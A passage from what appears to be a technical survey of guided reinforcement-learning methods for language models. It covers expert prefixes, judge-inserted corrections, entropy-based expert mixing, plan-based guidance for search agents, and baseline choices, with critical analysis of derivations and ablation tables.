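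They therefore don't settle the conflict between Liao and colleagues' results, which favour keeping the hint, and Agrawal and colleagues' results, which slightly favour removing it. The importance ratio may explain the difference, since Agrawal and colleagues used one and Liao and colleagues don't describe one.

### When the prefix becomes part of the answer

A third group of methods puts the expert's prefix in the answer instead of the prompt. The policy learns to reproduce all or part of the prefix and to continue from it. UFT (2025) starts rollouts from expert prefixes that get shorter as training goes on, while BREAD (2025) branches new rollouts from intermediate steps of an expert solution. Prefix-RFT (2025) picks prefixes of random length and imitates only the 20% of the expert's tokens where the policy is most uncertain.

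TRAPO, from Su and colleagues, gives the model a longer prefix of the expert solution on harder problems. It samples responses to each prompt in several small batches, starting without a prefix. If the success rate so far is at or below a threshold, the next batch gets a longer prefix, up to the full expert solution. TRAPO applies the trust-region SFT loss to the expert's tokens and GRPO to the rest.

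*MOER* (October 2026) argues against using GRPO on the continuations. It treats text written after an expert's prefix as off-policy, so it applies the same loss to the continuations as to the expert's text.

Its own method begins by giving the policy the expert's complete reasoning, so the policy writes only the final solution. After 50 steps, the share of the reasoning that the policy receives falls from 100% to 10% along a cosine curve. If a continuation leads to a wrong answer, the trainer replaces it with the full expert trace. This ensures that every guided sample is correct without further sampling, but it also slows the withdrawal of help. If the scheduled prefix is 10% and half of the continuations fail, the expert still supplies 55% of the reasoning on average.

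As evidence of a shift, *MOER* measured average token probabilities during training and found that the policy gave clearly lower probabilities to the continuations than to its plain rollouts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy sampled both kinds of text. A lower average mainly indicates that its choices were more spread out after an unfamiliar prefix, which doesn't make the continuations off-policy. A stronger argument for a shift is that the plain policy would seldom have written the prefix.

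The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, show how much each part matters. "General" is the average of three benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Version | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| Full expert trace with the new losses | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| Shrinking prefix, failed continuations kept | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Shrinking prefix, GRPO on continuations | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| Full method | 49.1 | 59.0 |

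Replacing failed continuations makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the guided samples' success rate fell to zero and entropy exploded, so the 46.2 comes from a checkpoint of a run that collapsed. One likely reason for the collapse is that the loss for guided text has no clipping, so nothing limits the penalties on failed continuations.

Treating the continuations as off-policy adds only 0.2 points in mathematics. With GRPO on the continuations, answers grew excessively long late in training, so the change may matter more for stability than for accuracy. But the off-policy treatment doesn't correct for how rarely the policy would reach the prefix. It replaces the GRPO loss with one that gives most tokens a fifth of the weight, and scaling down the GRPO loss might have worked as well. POPE and PrefixRL also train on continuations as on-policy data, apparently without this instability.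 They don't imitate the prefix, and they learn from both successful and failed continuations, whereas *MOER* keeps only the successful ones.

Shrinking the prefix adds half a point over giving the full expert trace every time. The paper reports that continuations were always more accurate than plain rollouts and that the gap closed during training. It presents this as evidence that the policy was learning the expert's skill, but the gap would close as the prefix got shorter even if the policy had learned nothing.

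On other models, the method tied with LUFFY on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and led by about one point on the 7B and 14B Instruct models. Its lead was larger on programming, where it scored 38.3% against 33.8% on LiveCodeBench with answers about a third as long.

The paper's comparisons with earlier prefix methods are harder to interpret. Prefix-RFT averaged 44.3 in mathematics, slightly below the 45.5 listed for ordinary reinforcement learning. *MOER* attributes this to failed continuations, which it says turn the method back into plain GRPO. TRAPO collapsed to 2.0, with its answers growing explosively in length, whereas Su and colleagues had reported 56.6 on five benchmarks with the same base model. A difference that large probably comes from settings or implementation. It suggests that TRAPO is fragile, but doesn't show how well the method works when it trains properly.

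## How much correction should be inserted into a rollout?

In *MInTRL* (Chen et al., September 2026), training worked best when corrections written by another model made up 2–4% of the tokens, and heavy correction did worse than none. That percentage probably doesn't apply to other methods, because the harm a correction does to training also depends on where it is inserted and how unlikely it is under the policy.

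### One rollout, two corrections

A prefix can help only with the opening of a solution, whereas MInTRL intervenes after the policy makes a mistake. In one rollout from Chen and colleagues, the policy had to find the number of trees in a ring from two counts that started at different trees. It extracted the numbers correctly but subtracted them as if the trees stood in a line, and got 76. The judge kept the numbers and deleted the subtraction, and a short correction then redirected the argument to the offset between the two starting trees.

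The policy then found an offset of 21 from one tree and −97 from another, and concluded that no such ring could exist. The judge deleted this conclusion, and a second correction pointed to the apparent contradiction. The policy then worked out that offsets around a ring can differ by a whole number of laps. These two differ by 118, so the number of trees must divide 118. It must also be greater than 97 to allow an offset of 97, so there are 118 trees.

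Qwen3-4B-Instruct serves as both judge and corrector. As judge, it returns the number of the first step that the solution can't recover from, where a step is roughly a paragraph or a block of code. An unfinished argument or an unusual but valid approach doesn't count as an error. As corrector, it is given only the problem and the text before the deleted step, not the judge's criticism, so a correction is simply what this model would have written next.

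The judge is sometimes wrong. In another rollout, the policy fixed its own sign error and correctly found $f'(1)=-1$. The judge rejected the fix, and the correction restored the wrong sign, which led to a wrong final answer. Such a correction gets no reward, because the reward depends on the final answer, but it still ruins a good solution. For this reason, and because corrections matter less as the policy improves, MInTRL stops correcting after 200 of its 500 updates and continues with ordinary GRPO.

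### A loss without an importance ratio

GRPO would need importance ratios for the inserted tokens, and these become unstable over a long answer. Chen and colleagues avoid them by starting, as Yao and colleagues did, from the aim of raising reward while staying close to the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

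$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=R(y)-V,\qquad V=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The constant $V$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the sampled rollouts:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\big(R(y)-V\big)\right)^2\right]$$

This is a separate equation for each answer, and it doesn't include the probability that the trainer sampled that answer. A policy that satisfies all the equations has zero loss, whichever answers the trainer checks. A policy gradient, by contrast, is an average over the policy's own answers, so it changes when other answers replace them.

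The argument is correct for a policy that fits every equation, but training doesn't get that far. The gradient of the loss for one rollout is

$$2\beta\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\big(R(y)-V\big)\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

At the start of an update the logarithm is zero, so the gradient is $-2\beta(R-V)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. A step against this gradient is the ordinary policy-gradient step without an importance ratio, so it has the usual bias towards whatever the corrected rollouts contain.

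In practice the equations also contradict one another. Chen and colleagues replace $V$ with the mean reward of eight unassisted rollouts and set $\beta$ to 0.001. Suppose the policy succeeds a quarter of the time. The exact $V$ is then about 0.9986, and each correct answer should become four times as likely, which brings their total probability to 1. Replacing $V$ with the mean reward of 0.25 would require each correct answer to become $e^{750}$ times as likely, which is impossible. No policy can satisfy all the equations, so the result does depend on which answers the trainer samples. The loss is best understood as an uncorrected policy gradient with a weak penalty on changes in each rollout's probability.

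### Does the constant anchor follow?

MInTRL has two versions. MInTRL-Proxy uses the loss above unchanged. MInTRL-Const replaces the log-probability of every inserted token in the reference probability $\pi_t(y)$ with a constant $\kappa$, which is −0.2 for mathematics (a probability of 0.82) and −0.1 for programming. Chen and colleagues based these values on the average log-probability that the correcting model gave its own tokens. They reason that a weak policy may assign a useful correction such a low probability that using that probability as the reference would restrain the policy too much.

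The constant doesn't follow from the derivation. The $\pi_t$ in the equation comes from the KL penalty, and the replacement is no longer a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues accept this and present it as a practical device. Rearranging the loss shows what it does. MInTRL-Const is the same as MInTRL-Proxy with $R-V$ replaced by

$$R-V+\beta\sum_{s\ \text{inserted}}\big(\kappa-\log\pi_t(y_s)\big)$$

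Every inserted token that the policy gives a probability below 0.82 therefore adds a bonus, whether or not the final answer is right. Suppose a rollout contains 100 inserted tokens with an average log-probability of −2. The bonus is $0.001\times100\times1.8=0.18$. If the policy's unassisted success rate is 10%, a failed rollout's advantage rises from −0.10 to +0.08, and the first gradient step makes the whole rollout more likely. The constant adds a mild form of imitation, strongest for the tokens the policy gives the lowest probability, although Chen and colleagues describe their method as learning from outcome rewards without an added imitation loss.

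### How far can corrections reach?

The $(1/\nu)^N$ bound on how much rarer corrected rollouts can be comes from Chen and colleagues' coverage theorem. The theorem assumes that every corrected token is the right one and that the policy gives it a probability of at least $\nu$. For a rollout $y$ with at most $N$ corrected tokens, from the corrected distribution $\mu_N$,

$$\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\mu_N(y)}=\prod_{s\ \text{corrected}}\pi_t(y_s)\ \ge\ \nu^N$$

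because the tokens that the policy wrote have the same probability in both distributions and cancel. With $\nu=0.01$ and three corrected tokens, this gives the factor of a million. It is only an upper limit, and corrections may not find any new answers at all.

Chen and colleagues assume that a model can learn from answers too unlikely for it to find by sampling, but only if their probability is above some floor. Suppose sampling can find answers with a probability of at least one in a thousand, and the floor is one in a billion. Three corrected tokens keep every answer above the floor, but a fourth could put some below it. The harm from too much correction therefore follows from the assumptions.

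The theorem doesn't help much in choosing how much correction to insert. $N$ counts tokens, and a single correction can have 64 of them, which makes the limit a factor of $10^{128}$. The real factor is far smaller because most of those tokens will be much likelier than 1%, but it can't be calculated from the theorem. Thresholds for individual answers also work poorly for long solutions. If the average log-probability per token is −0.3, a particular 1,000-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-130}$, even on a problem the policy always solves.

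### Results with a judge

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced the closest competitor, MENTOR, in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. MENTOR mixes an expert's token probabilities into the policy's own. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with each method and with GRPO, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks in each subject.

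| Training | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, code | 4B, mathematics | 4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.40 | 40.35 | 14.76 | 52.48 |
| GRPO | 17.74 | 47.01 | 52.71 | 65.83 |
| MENTOR | 26.01 | 50.76 | 55.35 | 71.80 |
| MInTRL-Proxy | 29.62 | 55.63 | 51.18 | 71.89 |
| MInTRL-Const | 35.45 | 61.95 | 55.73 | 72.63 |

The gains are large for the smaller model, but for the 4B model, the lead over MENTOR in mathematics is 0.38 points on 90 problems, or about a third of a problem. MInTRL-Proxy, the version that follows the derivation, did worse than GRPO there.

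These scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, a choice that usually inflates results. It doesn't explain MInTRL-Const's lead, because MInTRL-Const has the same mathematics scores at the final checkpoint, while MENTOR's fall to 23.85 and 55.21. MInTRL-Proxy drops more, to 47.88 for the 4B model, compared with GRPO's 52.43.

MInTRL also compared well on training time. For the 1.7B model in mathematics, GRPO performed worse than MInTRL even when it trained for more wall-clock time. During the guided phase, MENTOR took 2.5 to 3.45 times as long as MInTRL-Const.

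One likely reason for the smaller gains at 4B is that the policy became better than its judge. The judge scores 43.06 in mathematics, which the 4B policy passed with GRPO alone. But a stronger judge didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores 51.32, MInTRL-Proxy improved in three of the four settings, while MInTRL-Const got worse in all four, by 9 points for the 1.7B model on code. They suggest that the policy assigns lower probability to another model family's wording, which makes it harder to learn from. The bonus in MInTRL-Const may add to the problem, since it grows as the inserted text becomes less likely, and they kept the same values of $\kappa$ when they changed the judge.

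### Intervening where the policy is uncertain

MENTOR has no judge and decides where to intervene from the policy's entropy. At each token it samples from

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=(1-w_t)\,\pi_\theta+w_t\,\pi_{\text{expert}},\qquad w_t=\min\left(1,\frac{H_t}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution and $\gamma$ is the 95th percentile of that entropy in the batch. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, the expert has a weight of 2% at a token with entropy 0.03 and 50% at one with entropy 0.75. At the most uncertain 5% of tokens, the expert decides alone. Both models must share a vocabulary. To save time, the policy drafts several tokens and the expert checks them together, using an acceptance rule that reproduces the mixture exactly.

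Inserting an expert's token is less off-policy where the policy is uncertain. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over ten words, each has a probability of 0.1, but if it gives one word 0.99, any other has at most 0.01. However, a policy can be confidently wrong. In the example of the zeros at the end of 100!, a policy that almost always answers 20 may have little entropy at the point where it goes wrong, so MENTOR would not correct the mistake, though a judge could still catch it.

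Jiang, Han and colleagues update the policy as if it had sampled these rollouts itself, with no correction for the expert's influence. Successful guided rollouts count only to the extent that they beat the unassisted average, failed ones do not count, and the weight on guided rollouts falls to zero over 120 steps. They argue that sparse guidance leads to many different correct solutions. A policy that always succeeds and can produce $K$ solutions can have an entropy of up to $\log K$, so learning from one fixed trace leaves little room for variety.

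On Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 46.7 with MENTOR and 42.8 with both GRPO and LUFFY. Where the expert intervened seemed to matter. The table compares ways of choosing those points, with results on MATH and the 2024 AIME.

| Guidance | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 76.8 | 14.2 |
| Random 20% of tokens | 77.6 | 14.8 |
| Least likely 20% of tokens | 77.0 | 13.3 |
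| By entropy | 81.4 | 18.3 |
| By entropy, weight never reduced | 78.2 | 13.9 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both the amount of guidance and its position differ. Changing the percentile from 95 to 80 made little difference, though, so the amount is probably not the main explanation. The last row suggests that withdrawing guidance matters about as much as placing it well. Each training step took about 2.6 times as long as with GRPO.

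At uncertain tokens, the expert often contributed words such as "wait" and "however". In *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), when a sentence ends and the policy is uncertain how to continue, a small network picks a connecting word of this kind and raises that word's probability to about one half. The policy writes everything else, and as in MENTOR, the update does not account for the change in sampling. Across two models and two training algorithms, the method's average score was 1.1 to 2.8 points above the best competitor's.

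A word like "however" contains no information about the problem, so some of the benefit of a correction may come just from making the policy reconsider. MInTRL's effects fit this idea. After training on code with MInTRL-Const, the share of answers that used "wait", "actually" or "maybe" near the start was 55 to 84 percentage points higher than with GRPO. Guided-RLVR does not test this idea in isolation, because it also rewards reasoning that makes the answer more predictable, and its small network first learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

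### Corrections from the policy itself

A policy can also correct its own work if it has a reference solution. *InT* (Yang, Bai et al., 2026) gives the policy its failed rollout and a correct solution. The policy lists the wrong steps and rewrites the first of them. It can do this because comparing two solutions is easier than finding one. *InT* discards any correction that contains the final answer.

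They tested the corrections on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. The model made 32 further attempts from each starting point.

| Starting point | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain problem | 40 | 0.10% |
| Rollout up to the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Rollout including the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Own correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| Own correction, no reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
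| Correction by a 30B model | 101 | 2.87% |

Deleting the error and letting the model retry from the same point gained almost nothing. The improvement comes from the content of the correction, and most of it depends on the reference solution. On another 176 problems, which the model had also failed with a hint, it solved 18 with corrections, 11 with hints, and 25 with both. Hints and corrections probably help with different mistakes, since more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, far beyond the opening that a hint usually covers.

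InT teaches the corrections through SFT before reinforcement learning begins. The SFT text is the rollout up to the error followed by the correction, without the successful continuation. In a test on 235 problems, the model trained this way solved 202. The number fell to 162 when the SFT text left out the rollout up to the error, and to 111 when the text included the continuation. Yang, Bai and colleagues had expected the continuation to hurt, because imitating one continuation narrows what the policy will explore later. Including the rollout up to the error helps because it makes the policy more likely to reach the point where the correction applies.

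On the four test benchmarks, InT averages 34.9 after reinforcement learning, compared with 32.0 for reinforcement learning alone, a gain of about 3 points. The reported averages, 33.7 and 28.3, show a larger gain of about 5.5 points because they also include the reward on the training problems. The 14-point gain in the abstract is on 40 selected olympiad problems and compares InT with the untrained model. Reinforcement learning alone accounts for nearly 12 of those points.

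MInTRL can also work without a stronger model. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as both policy and judge, and gave the judge a private outline of the solution. MInTRL-Proxy averaged 52.3 in mathematics, compared with 47.3 for GRPO. MInTRL-Const averaged only 48.5, perhaps because the policy already assigned high probability to most of the corrections.

### The shortest plan that works

ActGuide-RL, a method for search agents by Ji and colleagues, adjusts the amount of help to each question. The help comes from a list of reference actions, which contains a stronger agent's searches and page visits but not its reasoning or the pages it found. The prompt presents the first $k$ actions as a plan, and the policy still writes every action itself. In a comparison of formats, the reward was 85.7% with a plan in the prompt, 74.5% when the actions formed the start of the policy's answer,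 and 57.9% without help.

If eight attempts without a plan all fail, the trainer uses binary search to find the smallest $k$ that leads to a success. For a list of 12 actions, it might find that six are enough and three are too few, then try the lengths in between. This takes about four groups of rollouts instead of up to twelve.

Binary search assumes that a longer plan never makes success less likely, and chance can mislead it even when this is true. Ji and colleagues prove that repeated testing finds the right length if success rates are clearly above the target at sufficient lengths and clearly below it at shorter ones. With 12 actions, a margin of 20 percentage points and 95% confidence, their formula requires 79 groups of rollouts at each length. The method used in practice tests only one group at each length, so the length it finds is a rough estimate.

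A short plan limits the drift from the plain prompt, which they call off-policy risk:

$$R_k=\text{Var}\left(\sum_j\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z_j\mid x,z_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(z_j\mid x,g_k,z_{<j})}\right)$$

Here $g_k$ is the plan with $k$ actions and $z_j$ is the $j$-th token of a guided rollout. The sum is the logarithm of the whole rollout's importance ratio. When the sums are roughly normal, a variance of 4 means that 100 weighted rollouts provide about as much information as two ordinary ones. The actual update uses token ratios, which vary much less, so $R_k$ is better for detecting drift than for measuring error in the update.

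The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of questions that require web searches, including versions of the method with one part removed.

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary RL | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| ActGuide-RL | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 |
| No adaptive plan length | 27.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Help not reserved for failed groups | 24.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 |
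| No mixed objective | 22.3 | 21.8 | 21.0 |

Waiting for a failure mattered more than finding the shortest plan. The mixed objective, which trains the plain-prompt policy on guided rollouts, mattered at least as much on two of the three benchmarks. Ji and colleagues explain that without it, skills learned with a plan don't carry over to questions without one. The gains over ordinary training were smaller, at 4 to 11 points, on Qwen3-8B, which was already much better at these tasks.

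Small differences in this table mean little. When Ji and colleagues added irrelevant actions to the plans, equal to 10% of the total, the GAIA score rose 4 points to 39.8. The irrelevant actions are unlikely to have helped, and 4 points is only four of GAIA's 103 questions. With 20% irrelevant actions, the score fell to 29.1.

Ji and colleagues also tried a version in which the policy wrote every rollout without a plan and learned to match the token probabilities it would have had with one. It scored 36.9 on GAIA, about the same as ActGuide-RL, but only 30.3 on WebWalkerQA and 26.0 on XBench. They attribute the difference to the rollouts, which can't include useful pages that the policy never finds without a plan.

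### The amount of correction

The most direct evidence comes from MInTRL, where Chen and colleagues varied the number of reviews and the length of corrections. Accuracy peaked when the judge wrote about 2–4% of the tokens. When the judge wrote much more, accuracy fell below that of training with the same loss and no corrections. Off-policy text may not be the only cause of this decline, since more reviews also give the judge more chances to delete good reasoning. InT's corrections are about as sparse as the best-performing ones in MInTRL, typically under 200 tokens in rollouts that average nearly 7,000.

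Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, but with a much higher peak. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student writes rollouts and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token, without a reward for the final answer. The teacher sometimes took over writing the rollout. The student's best accuracy was 67.0% when the teacher wrote none of the tokens, 68.5% when it wrote 15.6%, and 64.5% when it wrote 31.5%.

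The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the student has a different learning signal and some inserted tokens are far more foreign than others. Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore also measure the off-policy load:

$$L_{\text{off}}=\frac1n\sum_{t\in T}\big[\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)\big]$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens the teacher wrote, $n$ is the length of the rollout, and each probability depends on the preceding text. If the teacher writes 4% of the tokens and the average gap is 5, the load is 0.2. It is the same if the teacher writes 20% with an average gap of 1. In their experiments, both the load and the accuracy of the rollouts rose quickly with the first stretch of teacher text and more slowly after that.

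The best amount also depends on the goal and the difficulty of the problems. The run with 31.5% teacher text had the lowest peak accuracy, but by the end it had kept about 2.25 times as large a share of its peak as the run without interventions. On MATH, about 3,000 teacher tokens were enough for 95% of the largest gain, while the harder AIME problems needed about 8,000. A fixed amount would therefore give too much help on some problems or too little on others.

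## How are guided samples kept apart from ordinary ones?

A trainer can give guided samples their own baseline, loss, sampling branch or training steps. A separate baseline hardly changes what the policy learns on average from its ordinary rollouts, but it matters more for the guided samples because it sets how strongly the policy imitates them. Most experiments compare whole methods, so there is little direct evidence about the effect of separation alone.

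### Two baselines for one group

LUFFY puts one expert trace in a group with seven ordinary rollouts and compares each sample's reward with the mean of all eight. When the expert trace succeeds, it raises that mean, which lowers the advantage of every ordinary rollout. A trainer could instead average only the ordinary rollouts' rewards and compare every sample, including the trace, with that mean. The table shows advantages without division by the standard deviation.

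| Correct ordinary rollouts | Baseline from | Baseline | Wrong rollout | Correct rollout | Expert trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | All eight | 0.125 | −0.125 | – | +0.875 |
| 0 of 7 | Ordinary only | 0 | 0 | – | +1 |
| 4 of 7 | All eight | 0.625 | −0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| 4 of 7 | Ordinary only | 0.571 | −0.571 | +0.429 | +0.429 |

When all seven rollouts fail, the pooled baseline gives each of them a negative advantage because the average includes a successful solution the policy didn't write. The ordinary-only baseline gives them zero advantage, so the whole update comes from the trace. With four correct rollouts, the two baselines are nearly equal. Pooling lowers each ordinary rollout's advantage by $(7-k)/56$, where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts.

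The penalty looks harmful, but it mostly averages out. For an ordinary rollout $y_i$, the pooled baseline is one eighth of the sum of its own reward, the six other ordinary rewards and the expert's reward of 1. Those other seven rewards don't depend on what $y_i$ contains. Since $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, subtracting them has no effect on average. Only the rollout's own share of the baseline makes a difference:

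$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-b_{\text{pooled}})\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\big]=\tfrac78\nabla J,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(R_i-b_{\text{ordinary}})\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\big]=\tfrac67\nabla J$$

Pooling therefore keeps the direction of the average gradient from ordinary rollouts and makes it about 2% larger, but it also adds noise. When all seven ordinary rollouts in a group fail, a baseline computed from them alone gives no update, while the pooled baseline pushes the policy slightly away from those seven answers.

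This argument holds only if the guided rewards don't depend on the ordinary rollouts. REX-RAG doesn't meet that condition, because it builds its redirected rollouts from ordinary ones that failed.

### Standard deviations and clipping

GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the samples. With rewards of 0 or 1, this division still can't change the direction of the average update for a single prompt. If the policy's success rate is $p$, then $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages $\nabla p/p$ over correct answers and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. Any rule that scores ordinary rollouts only by their correctness and the success counts therefore gives an average update that is some multiple of $\nabla p$, apart from distortions when a trainer divides each rollout's loss by its length.

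Pooling guided and ordinary samples in the baseline changes how much weight each prompt gets. If one of the seven ordinary rollouts succeeds, its normalised advantage is 2.45 with the ordinary-only baseline and 1.73 with the pooled one. Averaged over all possible groups, pooling gives a prompt with a 1% success rate about 13% less weight, and one with a 50% success rate about 1.5% more. For the ordinary rollouts, pooling therefore shifts training slightly away from hard prompts.

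When the baseline uses only ordinary rollouts and all of them fail, their standard deviation is zero. Dividing the trace's advantage by zero would give an infinite weight, so the trainer has to skip the division or cap the result.

Clipping also changes the direction of the update. Importance ratios keep the small penalties in an all-failed group cancelling as the policy drifts. Clipping removes the penalties on tokens that have become less than 0.8 times as likely as they were at sampling, so the rest no longer cancel. On average, the remaining penalties raise the probability of the tokens that became less likely, which pulls the policy mildly back towards the version that generated the batch. This happens only when each batch is used for several gradient steps, and LUFFY avoids it by not clipping its ordinary rollouts.

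### The baseline for guided samples

The same cancellation doesn't happen for guided samples, because the policy didn't write them under the prompt it is learning from. If guided samples come from a distribution $\mu$ and succeed with probability $q$, their average update with baseline $b$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(R-b)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(R-q)\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]+(q-b)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

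The first term on the right rewards guided samples that succeed and penalises those that fail. The second trains the model to imitate all guided samples, successful or not, with strength $q-b$, which depends on the choice of baseline.

For each prompt in MInTRL, Chen and colleagues sample eight control rollouts without help and eight that the judge may correct. They train on all sixteen but compute the baseline from the controls alone. Suppose two of the eight controls and six of the eight corrected rollouts succeed. The control baseline is 0.25, so a corrected rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 if it succeeds and −0.25 if it fails. A pooled baseline would be 0.5, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The imitation strength is 0.5 with the control baseline and 0.25 with the pooled one. It would be zero if the trainer compared corrected rollouts only with one another, as Beacon does with its hinted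 rollouts.

In MInTRL, this imitation applies mainly to the inserted words. The policy's own choices after a correction contribute zero on average, given the preceding text, although the judge also affects that average by deleting some of the policy's steps. The imitation also fades by itself. Chen and colleagues found that the reward gap between corrected and control rollouts, which is exactly $q-b$, narrowed towards zero during training.

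They considered a whole family of baselines computed from the $N_c$ control rewards $r_j$:

$$\hat V=\beta_1\log\left[\frac1{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c}e^{r_j/\beta_1}\right]$$

The control baseline $\hat V$ approaches the highest control reward as $\beta_1$ approaches zero, and the mean as $\beta_1$ grows. With one success among eight controls, it can be anywhere between 0.125 and 1. At 1, a successful correction would get zero advantage and every failure would get −1. MInTRL uses the mean, partly because earlier work had found it effective. The paper doesn't compare the control baseline with a pooled one, so the control baseline's contribution to MInTRL's results is unknown.

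### Sliding between pooled and separate baselines

The closest test of the baseline alone comes from November 2026. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, had the policy propose solution strategies for each problem, kept four dissimilar ones, and sampled eight rollouts with each strategy in the prompt. They then moved the baseline of each subgroup with a single coefficient $\lambda$:

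$$b_c=\mu_g+\lambda\,(\mu_c-\mu_g)$$

Here $\mu_g$ is the mean reward of all 32 rollouts and $\mu_c$ is the mean of one subgroup. The baseline is pooled at $\lambda=0$ and fully separate at $\lambda=1$. A negative $\lambda$ gives the more successful subgroups a lower baseline, which raises the advantage of all their rollouts. The MInTRL example above corresponds to $\lambda=1$ for the control rollouts and $\lambda=-1$ for the corrected ones.

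The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with one attempt and with the best of 16. The test prompts did not include a strategy.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, 1 attempt | Qwen3-8B, 16 attempts | Olmo3-7B, 1 attempt | Olmo3-7B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without strategies | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Strategies, λ = 0 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Strategies, λ = 0.3 | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
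| Strategies, λ = −0.3 | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

Moving part of the way towards separate baselines helped a little with 16 attempts, but moving away from them helped more. Neither beat ordinary GRPO on single attempts, because sampling with strategies had already lowered accuracy. Zhou and colleagues attribute that loss to the difference between training and test prompts.

They suggest that a negative $\lambda$ steers the policy towards strategies that work. That is doubtful if the loss keeps the strategy in the prompt, as their explanation of the lost accuracy implies, because the policy then has no strategy to choose and a bonus shared by every sample in a subgroup averages out. Before division by the standard deviation, the average gradient is $\nabla J$ times 0.94 at $\lambda=0.3$, 0.97 at zero and nearly 1 at −0.3. The differences in accuracy would have to come from noise, clipping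 (their settings allow eight gradient steps per batch), the weighting of prompts, or chance.

Their other results don't settle which. When they assigned each subgroup the offset of another, accuracy with 16 attempts fell to about 48 for both directions, below the pooled baseline. They take this as evidence that matching offsets to subgroups matters. But with correctly matched offsets, $\lambda=0.5$ also scored 47.9, while $\lambda=0.3$ scored 51.2 and $\lambda=0.7$ scored 49.4. This suggests that scores vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the baseline. They didn't try $\lambda=1$.

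The result may not carry over to guidance. Here the policy generated every rollout, and the better subgroup used the better strategy. When only some rollouts get outside help, the better subgroup is usually the one that got it, so a negative $\lambda$ would mostly strengthen imitation.

### A separate loss

An expert example can also stay out of the group altogether. CHORD, from Zhang and colleagues, adds an SFT loss to GRPO:

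$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The expert solutions and the rollouts can be for different problems. In the mathematics experiments, the SFT loss used 5,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and the rollouts used 20,000 different problems. Expert rewards can't enter a baseline, and $\mu$ directly controls the amount of imitation, which in LUFFY depends on how many rollouts succeed.

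In CHORD-μ, this weight falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so training shifts from mostly imitation to mostly reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tried constant weights, and all of them did worse. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 hurt training because the model had to follow two styles of reasoning at once. A weight of 0.02 did less damage but did not significantly improve on plain GRPO. They also tried tying $\mu$ to the average reward, so that imitation would stop as the policy improved. This could work, but it needed a lot of tuning.

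CHORD-φ keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's SFT gradient by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. This factor peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. LUFFY's shaping peaks at a lower probability, so it gives more weight to unlikely tokens. After multiplying by $\mu$ as well, an expert token's weight in CHORD-φ is at most 0.025, while GRPO has a weight of 0.9.

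The table shows accuracy on two competitions and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, together with the average length of answers to mathematics problems. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 659 |
| GRPO | 52.1 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
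| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

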